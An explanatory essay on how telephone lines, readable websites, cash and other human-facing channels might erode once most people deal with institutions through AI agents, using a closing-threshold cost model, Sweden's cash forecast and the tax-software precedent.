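# Erosion of human-facing channels once most people act through AI agents

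## Human-facing channels, AI agents and the question

Banks, insurers, shops and public offices let people deal with them in several ways, such as at a counter, by telephone, on a paper form or through a website. As most customers switched to cards, apps and websites, many institutions cut back the counters and telephone lines that other customers still wanted. AI agents may cause a similar shift. An AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks for a person, such as finding and buying a product, applying for a service or disputing a charge. If most people used agents for these tasks, institutions might redesign their services around agents, and someone who preferred to deal with an institution herself might find it impractical even where no rule forbade it.

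Take a woman whose home insurance runs out at the end of the month and who wants to renew it without an agent. She needs these things from the insurer:

- a renewal notice she can read, with the price, the cover and the end date, early enough for her to compare it with other offers
- a way of proving who she is that does not run through an agent
- a way to ask what a clause means, and to report that she now lets out a room
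- a price close to the one an agent would get for the same cover
- a means of payment she can operate
- a certificate she can keep
- somewhere to turn if the insurer later tells her that the policy lapsed

She can get nearly all of this today from an ordinary website and a telephone line. But each item can disappear separately, and losing any one may stop her from renewing. If she can read the whole policy online but has no way to report the lodger, the website is no use to her for this renewal.

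### Channels people can use and channels people answer

A human-facing channel is any means by which a person can deal with an institution unaided, such as a counter, telephone line, paper form, cash or readable web page. A human-staffed channel is one where an employee also answers. If software takes over the calls on a telephone line, the line is still human-facing but no longer human-staffed.

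Companies are already making that change. In September 2026, Virgin Media O2, a British broadband provider, announced an AI voice agent for calls about broadband faults (Jackson, 2026, *Virgin Media O2 UK launch a new AI voice agent*). A week later, BT began selling an "AI Receptionist" to other businesses (Jackson, 2026, *Fancy an AI receptionist?*), so small firms can now buy a similar tool instead of building one.

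A caller whose call is answered by software can still use the phone line but no longer reaches an employee. She may not mind if she is reporting a fault, but she probably will if she wants her insurer to overlook a payment that came two days late, because an employee may have some discretion and may use it. The consumer association Which? says in *The impact of AI adoption for telecoms customers* that a chatbot may spare customers a telephone call, but that reliance on chatbots could lead providers to cut customer service staff, to the detriment of vulnerable people and those unsure of digital technology. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found similarly mixed feelings about chatbots and voice agents. Some customers see them as a way to reduce the number of people available to help, and often hold that view whether or not the software solves problems faster, according to Jackson (2026),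 in *Ofcom – 1 in 12 UK adults use AI to help manage their telecoms services*.

### How an agent reaches an institution

The software that responds on the insurer's behalf is not the customer's agent, even if both run on the same model. Automation that performs one fixed step, such as renewing a policy each year, is not an agent either. Researchers define AI agents in different ways. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes in its surroundings, reasons with some autonomy and acts towards goals its user has set. It treats autonomy as a matter of degree, as does *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions which notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

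One way an agent can reach the insurer is through the website built for people, where it reads the screen, fills in the boxes and pays with card details its user has stored. Agents that operate screens and spend money are in ordinary use, and Wang and colleagues drew on 695 documented incidents in which deployed agents had failed the people using or encountering them. The insurer does not have to build anything for these agents, but it can obstruct them. The payments news site PYMNTS reported in *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) that Amazon blocks outside agents and that other retailers set different limits. As long as agents use the website built for people, the insurer has to keep it running, because the agents need it too.

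The agent may instead call an agent interface, an entry point built for software, which takes structured inputs rather than showing pages for people to read. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) add in *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* that every operation should have an explicit meaning and run predictably. An insurer's interface might offer an operation for renewing a policy, with fields for the policy number, the start date and the level of cover, each in a set format. A specification would list what the operation returns, what it changes and how it can fail. A person can guess what a badly labelled box means and go back a page if she is wrong, but such vagueness is a common cause of failure for software. Shopping protocols, the shared rules by which agents place orders with shops, are agent interfaces of this sort.

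An agent interface is the route that could leave the readable page without a purpose. Wang, Mei and colleagues expect that screens will often become "secondary interfaces for supervision, debugging, and exception handling". They reason from principles of software design and offer no data on what firms have done. They also grant that many systems must serve both people and software, and they do not expect graphical interfaces to disappear. Whether a secondary interface would be enough for the woman with the policy depends on whether it lets customers renew or only lets engineers supervise agents.

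The agent can also telephone the insurer, speaking in a synthetic voice. Like the agent on the website, it can do this even if the insurer has built nothing for agents. When software also answers the call, two programs talk over a line meant for people. The insurer's records would then show a busy telephone channel even though hardly any people were using it, so traffic on a human-facing channel is a poor guide to how many people still use it themselves.

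### How a channel erodes

The plainest form of erosion is closure, as when an insurer disconnects its telephone number. The insurer may instead ration access, opening the line only from ten until noon or making callers wait forty minutes. It may add a surcharge, such as £20 for renewing by post. It may also remove functions from a channel, so that the website still displays the policy but only an AI agent can change the cover.

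Researchers can count closures because each has a date and usually an announcement. Other forms of erosion are harder to see. An insurer that does not replace departing staff lengthens its queue without announcing it, and one that discounts renewals made through AI agents in effect adds a surcharge for everyone else. A website that has lost half its functions still counts as an open channel. Tallies of closed channels will therefore tend to understate how much a person has lost, and a rule that only forbids closure leaves an insurer plenty of room to make a channel useless.

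One insurer's choices may not matter much if she can switch to another. The worry is that most insurers will make the same choice. At the extreme, this would be what the social critic Ivan Illich called a radical monopoly, in which one type of product is so dominant that people can no longer meet a need without it.

### Carrying out, deciding and approving

People who want to act for themselves can mean different things by it. The woman may want to carry out the renewal herself by reading the notice, filling in the form and paying. She may be happy to leave that to an agent as long as she decides on the insurer, the cover and the price she will accept. Or she may want only to approve the agent's choice of policy before the agent pays.

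*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) gives designers a finer scale, which sorts agents by the role left to the user. An operator directs everything the agent does. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. A consultant supplies preferences and expertise while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, meets a high risk or needs permission. An observer can only watch the logs and press an emergency switch. Such scales predate AI agents, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment.

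Feng and colleagues' scale has no role for someone who carries out her own renewal, because all five of its roles assume she is using an agent. Operators and collaborators still make the decisions. The consultant role is less clear, because an agent that asks for her preferences and then chooses may or may not have left the choice with her.

She could lose the ability to carry out the renewal herself and still decide which policy to take. If every insurer accepted renewals only through agent interfaces, she could no longer fill in a form, but she could read the offers, choose one and tell her agent to accept it. To decide this way, she would need to be able to read the terms somewhere other than in the agent's summary, and the agent would need to present the alternatives fairly and then do what she said. So even a person who cares only about deciding has reason to want some human-facing channels,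 above all the readable notice, and a way to check afterwards that the insurer holds the policy she chose.

Human approval protects less than it appears to. Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people assigned to check automated recommendations came to accept them without the required scrutiny. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" among the unsolved problems of the approver's role. A customer who has approved a year of sensible purchases will probably not read the next policy summary very closely.

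There is some evidence that people make these distinctions themselves. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person judged nine tasks from a pool of 45, one from each of nine areas of life. When asked how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, people chose "the entire amount" in 15.0% of answers and "none" in 16.0%. In personal finance, the shares were 17.0% and 18.7%. People who wanted at least a little automation then described in their own words how the AI should do it. In 48.0% of the usable descriptions, they asked it to perform the task or produce the result, in 66.2% to help or work alongside them, and in 25.6% to do both. One participant would let the AI find and coordinate appointment times if it asked for approval before confirming any.

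Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour handing over much of the work while keeping involvement, oversight or the final say. The descriptions only partly support this, since people explicitly reserved review, approval or the final decision in just 8.8% of them, though some of those who asked for help may have taken this control for granted. Anyone who wanted no automation of a task never saw the question, so the woman with the insurance policy would have left no description. The survey is better evidence that people can distinguish carrying out a task from making the decision than of how many would insist on doing either themselves.

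### How far agents have spread, and what evidence there is

By late 2026 a majority of people in Britain were talking to AI, but few were using it for errands of this kind. In November Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) put use among adults at about two thirds, and Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gave the exact figure as 64%. Yet in the Ofcom figures that Jackson reported in September, only 8% of adult internet users had dealt with any AI service about their broadband, mobile or telephone in the past year. Six per cent had used one to resolve a problem, 3% to compare offers and 2% to complain. These figures overstate the use of agents, since a provider's own chatbot counts as an AI service. Ofcom still described an agent that picks a broadband deal and prepares it for the customer's approval as something for the future.

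Shopping has gone further, at least up to the point of payment. Nearly half of online shoppers use AI before buying, according to PYMNTS's *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying* (July 2026), but that doesn't mean they let an agent buy for them. Most consumers in the European research covered by Sandle's *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (2026) were comfortable with advice from AI but not ready to give an agent control of their money. Even retailers lack a good count of agents' purchases, because they cannot connect agents' visits to sales (PYMNTS, *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales*, December 2026).

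None of these surveys describes a public that mostly renews, applies or complains through agents, and the evidence on what institutions would do in that case is indirect. Cost models can show when an insurer would gain by closing a channel, but the result depends on quantities nobody has measured for agents, such as how many customers would leave. Records of closed bank branches, app-only services and discontinued letters show what institutions did in earlier shifts between channels, but most customers in those shifts moved to another channel they used themselves. Natural experiments, which estimate the effects of a change people did not choose, such as an office closing, have the same limitation.

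Surveys and choice experiments measure who wants to act in person, but mostly among people who have little experience of the alternative. In some markets software already places most of the orders, so people who still trade by hand can be compared with it. Professionals dominate those markets, however, and the results may not apply to ordinary consumers such as insurance customers. Shopping agents now in use are the closest case, but they are new and most shoppers do not yet use them. Automated telephone lines and public offices have a longer record, though the automation there generally belongs to the institution, and people still deal with it themselves rather than through an agent. Laws that require a human or offline channel show what legislators have been willing to protect, usually against cashless shops or online-only services. It is unclear whether the same rules would work against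 an insurer that had redesigned its services for AI agents.

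## Why a channel closes while some people still want it

When an insurer closes a telephone line, it loses money only on the callers who leave the company. A caller who is annoyed but moves to the website still pays her premium and costs less to serve. The insurer can therefore profit from closing a line that thousands of people still want, as long as it saves more than it loses from the callers who leave.

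### The closing threshold

Suppose an insurer has N customers and earns a margin of m a year on each. Its telephone line costs a fixed amount F a year. A share s of the customers use the line, and each of them costs c more to serve than a customer who uses the website. If the insurer closed the line, a fraction L of the line's users (the leaving share) would leave the insurer, and the rest would switch to the website.

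With the line open, the insurer earns Nm − sNc − F. With the line closed it earns Nm − LsNm, because it no longer pays for the line but has lost the margin on everyone who left. Keeping the line is the better choice if

sN(Lm − c) > F

and, as long as Lm is larger than c, that is the same as

s > F / (N(Lm − c))

The right-hand side is the closing threshold, the share of customers below which keeping the channel costs the provider more than closing it. The term Lm − c is what an average user of the line adds to the insurer's profit if the line stays open. Lm is the margin on her policy multiplied by the chance that she would leave if the line closed, and c is the extra cost of serving her by telephone. If Lm is smaller than c, the average user reduces the insurer's profit, so closing the line is more profitable however many people use it.

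Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, a margin of £100 on each, an extra cost of £20 per telephone user and a fixed cost of £100,000. These invented figures show how much depends on L.

| Leaving share (L) | Value of one telephone user (Lm − c) | Closing threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | £60 | 17% of customers |
| 0.5 | £30 | 33% of customers |
| 0.3 | £10 | 100% of customers |
| 0.2 or less | nothing, or a loss | the line never pays |

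If 30% of callers would leave when the phone line closed, the insurer would break even on keeping it only if every customer used it. At that level of use, closing the line would lose the insurer 3,000 customers and £300,000 of margin, but save £100,000 in fixed costs and £200,000 in extra service costs. If fewer customers used it, the insurer would do better by closing it.

Every row uses the same costs and margin. An outsider who knows that a third of an insurer's customers contact it by phone can't tell whether the insurer will keep the phone line open, because that depends on what those customers would do if it closed.

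How much callers value the line affects the calculation only through their willingness to leave. A customer who would never consider moving to another insurer adds nothing to L, even if she hates the website. The insurer may also close the line for a small gain. Suppose 1,500 customers use the line and L is 0.8, just under the insurer's threshold. The line costs £130,000 a year and closing it would lose £120,000 of margin, so the insurer gains £10,000 by closing it. A surcharge of £7 a year on each telephone user would cover the difference, provided it drove few of them away. Most of them might prefer paying the surcharge to losing the line, but an insurer that compares only the line's cost with the lost margin will close it.

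### How one closure leads to another

The leaving share, L, depends partly on where people can go. A caller whose insurer closes its phone line can move to a rival that still has one. If the rivals have closed theirs too, she would gain little by moving and will probably put up with the website. Each rival that closes its line therefore lowers L for the insurers that still have one.

Suppose a quarter of the insurer's customers use the line. While every rival also has a line, L is 0.8 and the threshold is 17%, so the insurer keeps it. Then several rivals close theirs and L falls to 0.5. The threshold rises to 33%, so closing becomes the better choice, even though the insurer's customers call as often as before and its costs have not changed. When it closes the line, L falls again for the insurers that still have one.

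With these figures, the same market can settle in either of two states. If every insurer has a line, each has good reason to keep it. If most have closed theirs and L is down to 0.3, an insurer that still has one gains by closing it. Customers want the telephone just as much in both cases, but each insurer's best choice depends on what the others have already done. A few early closures, perhaps for unrelated reasons, may be enough to move the market from the first state to the second.

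Closures also reduce use of the channels that remain. Someone who has to set up an online account with her bank may find she can manage one with her insurer too, and stop phoning both companies. So s falls towards the threshold as the threshold rises.

The pull towards closure is stronger when a channel has a network effect, meaning that its value to one person depends on how many others use or accept it. Cash is the standard example. Shoppers have little reason to carry notes if few shops take them, and shops have little reason to keep change if few shoppers carry notes. *När slutar svenska handlare acceptera kontanter?* ("When will Swedish merchants stop accepting cash?"; Arvidsson, Hedman and Segendorf, 2018) describes this as a two-sided market. When the first few shops and shoppers give up cash, its value to everyone else falls slowly at first and then faster. Past some point the decline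 continues without any outside push, which economists call tipping. Tipping can also favour a new channel, as when the Mexican government gave debit cards to benefit recipients and more small shops began to take cards.

An insurer's telephone line has a much weaker network effect, because it works just as well for the caller if no other insurer has one. One insurer closing its line can still affect others if they share a supplier, such as a call-centre contractor that has to spread its fixed costs over fewer clients whenever one leaves.

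This difference affects what could stop the closures. If callers go looking for an insurer that still answers the telephone, one insurer can serve them all. On the figures above, a specialist whose customers all use the telephone would earn £80 from each after the extra service cost, so 1,250 customers would cover the £100,000 fixed cost. In a market of ten insurers with 10,000 customers each, that is just over 1% of all customers. A channel without a network effect should therefore survive somewhere as long as a small minority will change insurer to get it. The woman renewing her home insurance could still ring somebody, but she would probably pay more for her policy. To make the same profit per head as its rivals, the specialist would have to charge each customer £40 more than they do if it had 5,000 customers, and £100 more if it had 1,250.

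No specialist can keep cash in use in the same way, because one shop that takes notes is not much use to someone who can't spend them anywhere else. People who can't switch channels may slow the decline, since L cannot fall below their share of the users. In the example, however, that share would have to be well above 30% to keep any line open. Otherwise, a declining channel needs a surcharge on its users, a state subsidy, or a law that forbids providers to close it.

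### A forecast for Swedish cash

Sweden is an unusually clear test of this reasoning because researchers estimated when one channel, cash payment in shops, would end there. Swedish shops were also free to stop accepting cash when they liked. Jonas Hedman, one of the three researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that Swedish contract law takes precedence over the rule that cash is legal tender. A customer who walks past a sign refusing cash has in effect agreed to it. In Denmark, payment law comes first, and a shop has to accept legal tender.

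Arvidsson, Hedman and Segendorf (2017), in *Cashless Society*, set out the model. A shop already takes cards and has to decide whether to take cash as well. It earns a margin x on each krona of sales, pays a variable cost v on each krona it receives in cash, and pays a fixed cost c for handling cash at all. Cash is worth taking if cash sales are at least

r* = c / (x − v)

This is the closing threshold written with different symbols and with L set at 1, because Arvidsson and colleagues assumed, for simplicity, that every cash customer would leave a shop that stopped taking cash. They also noted that Swedish shops may not charge extra for a particular means of payment, so a shop could not make cash users cover the cost and had to either serve them at a loss or refuse cash.

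Arvidsson and colleagues surveyed members of two retail trade associations in April 2017 to get figures for the calculation. They sent the questionnaire to 6,787 shops and received 741 complete replies (10.9%). Of the shops that replied, 97% took cash, and cash made up 18% of sales by value. They based the calculation on an average member of the larger association, with a turnover of 8.5 million kronor and a margin of 32%. From the replies, they estimated a fixed cost of just under 175,000 kronor a year and a variable cost of 0.27% of cash sales. Dividing 175,000 by 0.32 − 0.0027 gives a threshold of about 550,000 kronor, or 6.5% of turnover, which they report as about 7%.

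They then asked when the average shop would reach it. Between 2010 and 2016 the share of purchases made in cash had fallen by 15% a year, according to surveys by the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. If that continued, a cash share of 18% would stand at 18 × 0.85^t after t years. It would reach 7% when

t = ln(7/18) / ln(0.85) ≈ 5.8 years

That is October 2022, counting from the start of 2017. Arvidsson and colleagues arrived at just over six years and named 24 March 2023, which fits an unrounded threshold of about 6.5%. Rounding the threshold moves the date by five months, so naming a particular day was more a way of getting attention than a measure of the forecast's precision. The forecast made headlines in several countries about the first cashless society.

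If anything, they expected cash to go sooner than they had calculated, because the calculation left out network effects. They suggested that as shops stopped taking cash, the fixed costs of cash transport and other services would be shared among fewer shops. Banks might cut their own cash services, above all in the countryside. The first shops to refuse cash would take the criticism, which would make it easier for others to follow. A quarter of the merchants themselves expected to stop taking cash by 2020, and another quarter by 2025. Among shops where cash was already 10% of sales or less, 43% expected to stop by 2020.

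### Why shops went on taking cash

The forecast of cash use was fairly accurate. A steady decline of 15% a year would have brought the share to just under 7% at the end of 2022, and TechCentral reports that Hedman put the actual figure at 8% of business payments. The Riksbank's *Payment habits in Sweden* (2026) instead measures the share of people who paid cash for their last purchase in a shop, which was 40% fifteen years ago, 10% in 2023 and 5% in 2025.

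Shops kept taking cash for longer than the model predicted. In June 2023, three months after the forecast date, 88% of retailers still took it, the same share as a year earlier, according to Svensk Handel's *Acceptans av kontanter som betalmedel* (2023), a survey by the Swedish retail trade federation. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025* (2025) put acceptance lower, at 71% of small retailers, restaurants and hairdressers in the autumn of 2024. Its *Payments Report 2026* (2026) put the figure at 67% a year later. The firms that took cash estimated that it made up only 7% of their customers' payments. Its share of their sales was probably even lower, because cash is most common for small purchases. Many shops were therefore still taking cash at a level where the model predicted they would refuse it.

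The assumption that every cash customer would leave is plainly too strong, but relaxing it makes the puzzle worse. If only half of cash sales would be lost, the threshold for the average shop rises from 6.5% to 13%, and the shop should have given up cash years earlier.

When Arvidsson and colleagues asked merchants how sales would change if the shop stopped taking cash, 53% expected a fall of 6–10%, 30% a fall of 1–5% and 16% no change. With cash at 18% of sales, a fall of 6–10% means losing about 33–56% of cash sales. A shop with average costs would have broken even on refusing cash if it lost 6.6% of its total sales. Nearly half the merchants expected to lose less than that, yet almost all of them still took cash in 2017, when refusing it should already have paid unless their costs were well below average.

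Part of the answer is that most shops differ from the average. In the Riksbank's 2024 survey, 85% of firms selling essential goods (food, fuel and medicines) took cash, but only 45% of those selling building materials did. The share of customers who pay in cash also varies. Svensk Handel's *Kontanthantering i svensk detaljhandel 2024* (2024), a survey of 880 members, put it at 11.9% in grocery shops and 5.7% in shops selling things people buy less often, such as clothes and furniture. A grocer could be comfortably above a threshold that a furniture shop had fallen below, so a single date for the average shop is a poor guide to when either will stop taking cash.

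Merchants also seem to notice less of the cost of cash than the researchers measured. The shops in the 2017 survey spent an average of 113 minutes a day handling cash. Including fees and equipment, cash cost them 4.1% of cash sales, while debit cards cost about 0.4%. Yet only 40% of merchants thought the cost of cash was high, while 54% thought the same of debit cards. Arvidsson and colleagues conclude that merchants overlook the labour. Some merchants may be right to discount it, because refusing cash won't reduce the wage bill if the owner counts the takings after closing time or an assistant does it in a quiet half hour. If the true saving were only half of the estimated fixed cost, the threshold would drop to just over 3%, and the average shop would not reach it until 2027 on the same 15% decline.

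Refusing cash can also bring losses beyond the lost cash sales. In 2017, merchants rated customers' disapproval as the most important factor in deciding whether to stop taking cash, at 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, just ahead of the effect on sales. Some of the disapproving customers may pay by card, since nearly half of Swedes think the decline of cash is a bad thing. Firms told the Riksbank in 2024 that they took cash mainly because customers asked for it, but many also wanted to include certain customers or to be ready for a crisis or war. Cash lets a shop keep selling when its card terminal has no connection, a benefit that isn't reflected in cash's share of ordinary sales.

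The feedback between shops also looks weaker than the theory suggested. When merchants rated the factors in their decision, whether nearby shops had stopped taking cash scored only 2.8 out of 5, one of the lowest scores. Most were describing a decision they had not yet made, and people may underrate how much they follow their neighbours. But later surveys also show little sign of a rush to stop taking cash. In 2024, 87% of Svensk Handel's cash-taking members had no plans to stop. In 2017, half of retailers had expected to stop by 2025, but Svensk Handel's *Acceptans av kontanter som betalmedel* (2026) reports that in April 2026, 78% did not expect their shop ever to stop.

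Costs still mattered. Among Svensk Handel members who had already stopped accepting cash, 53% named its cost as a reason, 52% the administration and 44% the small number of customers who used it. Security was the most common reason, at 55%. The risk of robbery doesn't depend much on whether cash makes up 6% or 8% of sales, so a shop worried about it might stop accepting cash while cash's share of sales is still well above the threshold.

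About a third of the firms that refused cash in the Riksbank's 2025 survey had never taken it. A new shop can open without a cash till and without turning away existing customers. Cash acceptance can then decline as new shops replace old ones, even if hardly any shop changes its policy. Telephone lines could become less common in the same way if new insurers start without them.

The law doesn't explain why cash acceptance lasted through these surveys. Food shops and pharmacies with staffed tills did not have to accept cash until 1 July 2026 (Yttergren, 2026, *Ny kontantlag i matbutiker 1 juli 2026*), and the latest survey dates from April 2026. However, some shops may have kept their cash tills because they expected the requirement.

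### Calling a country cash-free while most shops take cash

In *Old Soldiers Never Die*, Arvidsson, Hedman and Segendorf (2025) define a cash-free society as one where cash is no longer a generally accepted medium of exchange. Using the 2017 survey of 741 merchants and public data, they conclude that Sweden became one on 24 March 2023, the date they had given earlier.

That claim is hard to reconcile with the 88% of retailers who took cash three months later, if "generally accepted" has its ordinary meaning. It makes more sense as a claim about whether merchants profit from cash. Arvidsson had described it that way in *Transformation into a Cashless Sweden* (2018), telling a conference in Tokyo that the average Swedish merchant would earn nothing from cash sales after 2023. Hedman had gone further, saying that notes and coins might still exist but that people would not be able to use them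 in any practical sense. That part of the forecast has failed, because a Swede with a banknote can still buy food almost anywhere.

Even when most shops accept cash, a person may still be unable to live on it. About one in three people who had wanted to pay cash in a shop told the Riksbank that a shop had refused it at some point. Someone who wants to use cash for everything needs the grocer, the hairdresser and the builders' merchant all to take it, and most builders' merchants refuse it. Cash has eroded unevenly, so whether it is still practical depends a good deal on what someone is buying.

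The acceptance figures themselves differ by up to twenty points in the same year, because the surveys cover different shops.

| Survey | Who answered | Share taking cash |
|---|---|---|
| Arvidsson and colleagues, April 2017 | 741 members of two trade associations | 97% |
| Svensk Handel, June 2023 | 300 retailers, half of them grocers | 88% |
| Svensk Handel, May 2024 | 880 members of the federation | 91% |
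| Riksbank, autumn 2024 | 1,553 small retailers, restaurants and hairdressers | 71% |
| Riksbank, autumn 2025 | 898 small retailers, restaurants and hairdressers | 67% |
| Svensk Handel, April 2026 | 300 retailers, half of them grocers | 85% |

Svensk Handel's 2024 survey covered only its own members, while the Riksbank drew a random sample from each industry. The Riksbank points to this difference but says it is hard to know exactly what explains the gap. Its sample also left out firms with fifty or more employees and included hairdressers, who take cash less often than restaurants do. Half the respondents in the two smaller Svensk Handel surveys were grocers, nearly all of whom take cash. The 2026 figure of 85% is the midpoint between 95% of grocers and 75% of other retailers.

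The table's figures can be safely compared only within a series, so they do not show acceptance falling from 97% to 67% and then recovering. Even the two Riksbank surveys covered a somewhat different mix of trades. The clearest trend is among retailers other than grocers, where acceptance fell from 88% in 2020 to 75% in 2026, while grocers stayed at 95%. Non-grocery retailers have the fewest cash customers, so their acceptance fell as the closing threshold would lead us to expect, but much more slowly than forecast.

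The Swedish case suggests that, for telephone lines and readable websites, the threshold is a better guide to which providers will close a channel first than to when they will close it. A shop owner who dislikes turning people away can keep accepting cash at a loss for years, and 84% of the shops in the 2017 survey could decide for themselves whether to accept it. An insurer whose finance department reviews the cost of each channel may close an unprofitable one sooner. A shop also doesn't have to run anything separate to keep accepting cash, because the same assistant can take cards and banknotes at the same till, whereas a telephone line needs its own staff, or at least its own software.

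### If an agent made switching effortless

The Swedish shops that stopped taking cash also give a rough idea of what share of customers leave when they have an easy alternative. In 2024, Svensk Handel asked these shops what they did when a customer could pay only in cash. Of the 71 that replied, 27% directed the customer to Swish, a mobile payment app that most Swedes have, and 27% refused the sale. At another 11%, a staff member took the notes and paid with their own card. One retailer with about 4,000 customers a year said only a handful had nothing but cash.

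Very few sales can have been at stake in shops like that one, because most people who paid in cash were also carrying another way to pay. In the Riksbank's 2025 survey, 98% of people had paid by card in some form during the previous month. However, these shops presumably chose to stop taking cash because few of their customers depended on it, so L may have been higher in the shops that kept taking it.

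An AI agent could become the same sort of alternative for someone who now phones her insurer. By inference from the model, much depends on whether the agent makes it effortless to switch channels or to switch insurers, because a caller who loses her telephone line can do either.

If she stays with the insurer and lets the agent deal with it, L falls. If the line closed today, some callers would leave because they find the website confusing or can't face setting up an account. An agent would handle both, so the insurer could close the line knowing it would keep most of them. In the example, a fall in L from 0.8 to 0.3 raises the threshold from 17% to 100%. At 0.2 the line doesn't pay for itself even if everybody uses it.

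But the agent could just as easily take her to a rival. The Riksbank describes payment agents that act on a mandate: the user sets a maximum price and other conditions in advance, and the agent completes the purchase once they are met. A caller could make a staffed telephone line one of those conditions. Some people stay with their insurer today only because finding one with such a line and moving the policy is tedious. If an agent did this for them, the leaving share, L, would rise. At L = 1, the threshold in the example is 12.5%, lower than any in the table, so an insurer would have more reason to keep its telephone line.

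This protection lasts only while some insurer still has a telephone line for the agent to find. Once none does, changing insurer no longer gets the customer a line, and the agent only makes it easier to switch to another channel. Agents would therefore tend to raise L while telephone lines are common and lower it once they are rare. Insurers might keep their lines for longer than they otherwise would and then drop them more quickly, with less warning from the early closures.

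Neither kind of switching would become easier for people who refuse to use an agent or cannot use one. In a market where the other lines had closed, these people would be the main reason L stayed high. For L to stay at 0.4, four callers in ten would have to give up their home insurance altogether rather than renew it through an agent or a website. Even then, the line would pay only if half of the insurer's customers used the telephone.

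## Would AI agents close human channels or make them cheaper to keep?

The closing threshold rests on the assumption that querying a bill or renewing a policy is the same job whoever does it. If institutions come to expect agents, they may change the job too, with longer contracts, tighter deadlines or prices that change too often for a person to follow. A telephone line could then stay open while the tasks people use it for become unmanageable. The main arguments that human-facing channels will erode are about changes like these. The opposing arguments are mostly about cost, because software that can act for customers can also answer telephones and produce readable pages cheaply.

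### Illich's city

In *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich (1973) used the car as an example of a radical monopoly, meaning a monopoly held by a whole type of product rather than one brand. In Los Angeles, cars had practically ruled out walking and cycling. He explained that cars "create distance" because highways cut through places where people live, and people then need a car to cross the gaps.

Applied to AI agents, the argument would run as follows:

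1. Once most customers use agents, institutions design their procedures around what agents can handle.
2. Agents can handle more reading, more frequent decisions and shorter deadlines than people can.
3. People without an agent have to follow the same procedures.
4. So they can no longer manage, even if nobody has closed a channel or forbidden them to use it.

The procedures correspond to the reshaped city, and the work of getting through them corresponds to the distance. For example, a customer on a single-price electricity tariff can check a bill by subtracting the last meter reading from the new one and multiplying by the price. If the supplier moves to a tariff with a different price every half hour, which suits agents because they can run the washing machine when power is cheap, a 30-day bill depends on 1,440 prices and 1,440 quantities. The customer can still ring the supplier, but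 has little chance of finding a mistake to report. A wide choice of agents would not help the customer manage without one, just as a choice between Chevrolets and Fords did not help pedestrians.

The third premise is the weakest. A supplier can offer a flat tariff alongside a half-hourly one, whereas roads and footpaths compete for the same land. Illich also didn't object to every technology that most people use. Mitcham (1991), in an essay also titled *Tools for Conviviality*, points out that Illich approved of the telephone system. His test was whether anybody could easily use a tool, as often or as seldom as they liked, for their own purposes, without stopping others from doing the same. An agent could pass that test if other people's use of agents left everything else unchanged.

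A flat electricity tariff might become more expensive if customers who can shift their use to cheap hours leave it, because those who stay cost more on average to supply. Deadlines and laws are even harder to offer in two versions. The city analogy therefore works best for things everyone shares. It works less well for forms and pages, because an institution can keep a long version for agents and a short one for people.

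People often already depend on digital technology to deal with institutions. Quinton and Stefani argue in *Conviviality for Digital Degrowth* that digital technology has a radical monopoly on handling information, meaning that it has become the mandatory answer to any problem of that kind. This is a critique, not a measured finding. A customer who checks her bill on a website needs a device, a connection and usually an account, and agents would add to that dependence.

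### Rules that suit machines

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run them, and that this protection weakens as AI takes over the work. People now write, interpret and enforce the law. If AI systems did most of the drafting and interpreting, the rules might "optimize for machine-compatibility over human understanding", leaving citizens unable to find their way through them without AI. They imagine a similar dependence in culture, with no way to opt out, and compare it to needing a lawyer to deal with the legal system.

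Kulveit and colleagues place the claim about law among their more extreme scenarios and give no data for it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the same worry about AI agents whose legal reasoning nobody else can follow. But American income tax is a precedent of sorts, since software took over the calculations decades ago.

Zelenak (2010) argues in *Complex Tax Legislation in the TurboTax Era* that Congress used to spare ordinary taxpayers rules that needed long calculations, because people doing the sums by hand would have objected. The share of individual returns prepared by computer rose from 13% for 1987 to 67% for 1997 and 89% for 2006. Over the same period Congress added many "phase-outs", which withdraw a tax break gradually as income rises. In 1997 alone it attached them to new breaks for children, education, student loans and saving. The alternative minimum tax requires a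 second calculation with fewer deductions, and the taxpayer owes the higher of the two results. It also spread, from 20,000 people in 1970 to 1.3 million in 2001 and 4 million in 2005.

People could still file by hand, and 29% of those who prepared their own returns for 2006 did so without a computer. Zelenak objects instead that the software gave taxpayers a figure they couldn't have worked out themselves, so they couldn't judge whether it was fair or plan around it. Someone might buy a hybrid car for the advertised tax credit, then discover too late, from a correctly calculated return, that the alternative minimum tax had cancelled it.

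It is uncertain whether software led to the complexity. Zelenak thinks this is the simplest explanation but concedes that it would probably be impossible to prove. The jump between 2001 and 2005 came mainly from tax cuts that lowered the regular tax but not the minimum tax, so software may explain the lack of protest better than it explains the growth. In one supporting anecdote, a congressional staffer answered "Turbo Tax" when a writer for the Tax Policy Center, an American research group, asked him why people would put up with an especially complex measure.

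Machines can also make better rules practical. The IRS used to let people calculate interest with an inaccurate shortcut called the Rule of 78s. It withdrew the shortcut for most purposes in 1983, a year after the first mass-market financial calculator went on sale. Zelenak suspects a connection, but he struggled to find a convincing example of a good tax rule that tax software had made possible.

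An AI agent can explain the rules, which tax software of that period could not do. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI could translate technical material, bring out the assumptions behind an agency's conclusions, and let courts, Congress and the public question large records far more cheaply. An agent could have warned the car buyer before she paid. This is a good reply to the claim that people would not be able to understand the rules at all, but a weaker reply to the claim that they would need AI to understand them. It may even strengthen the second claim, because if everyone can get a plain summary in seconds, legislators will hear fewer complaints about the length of the original.

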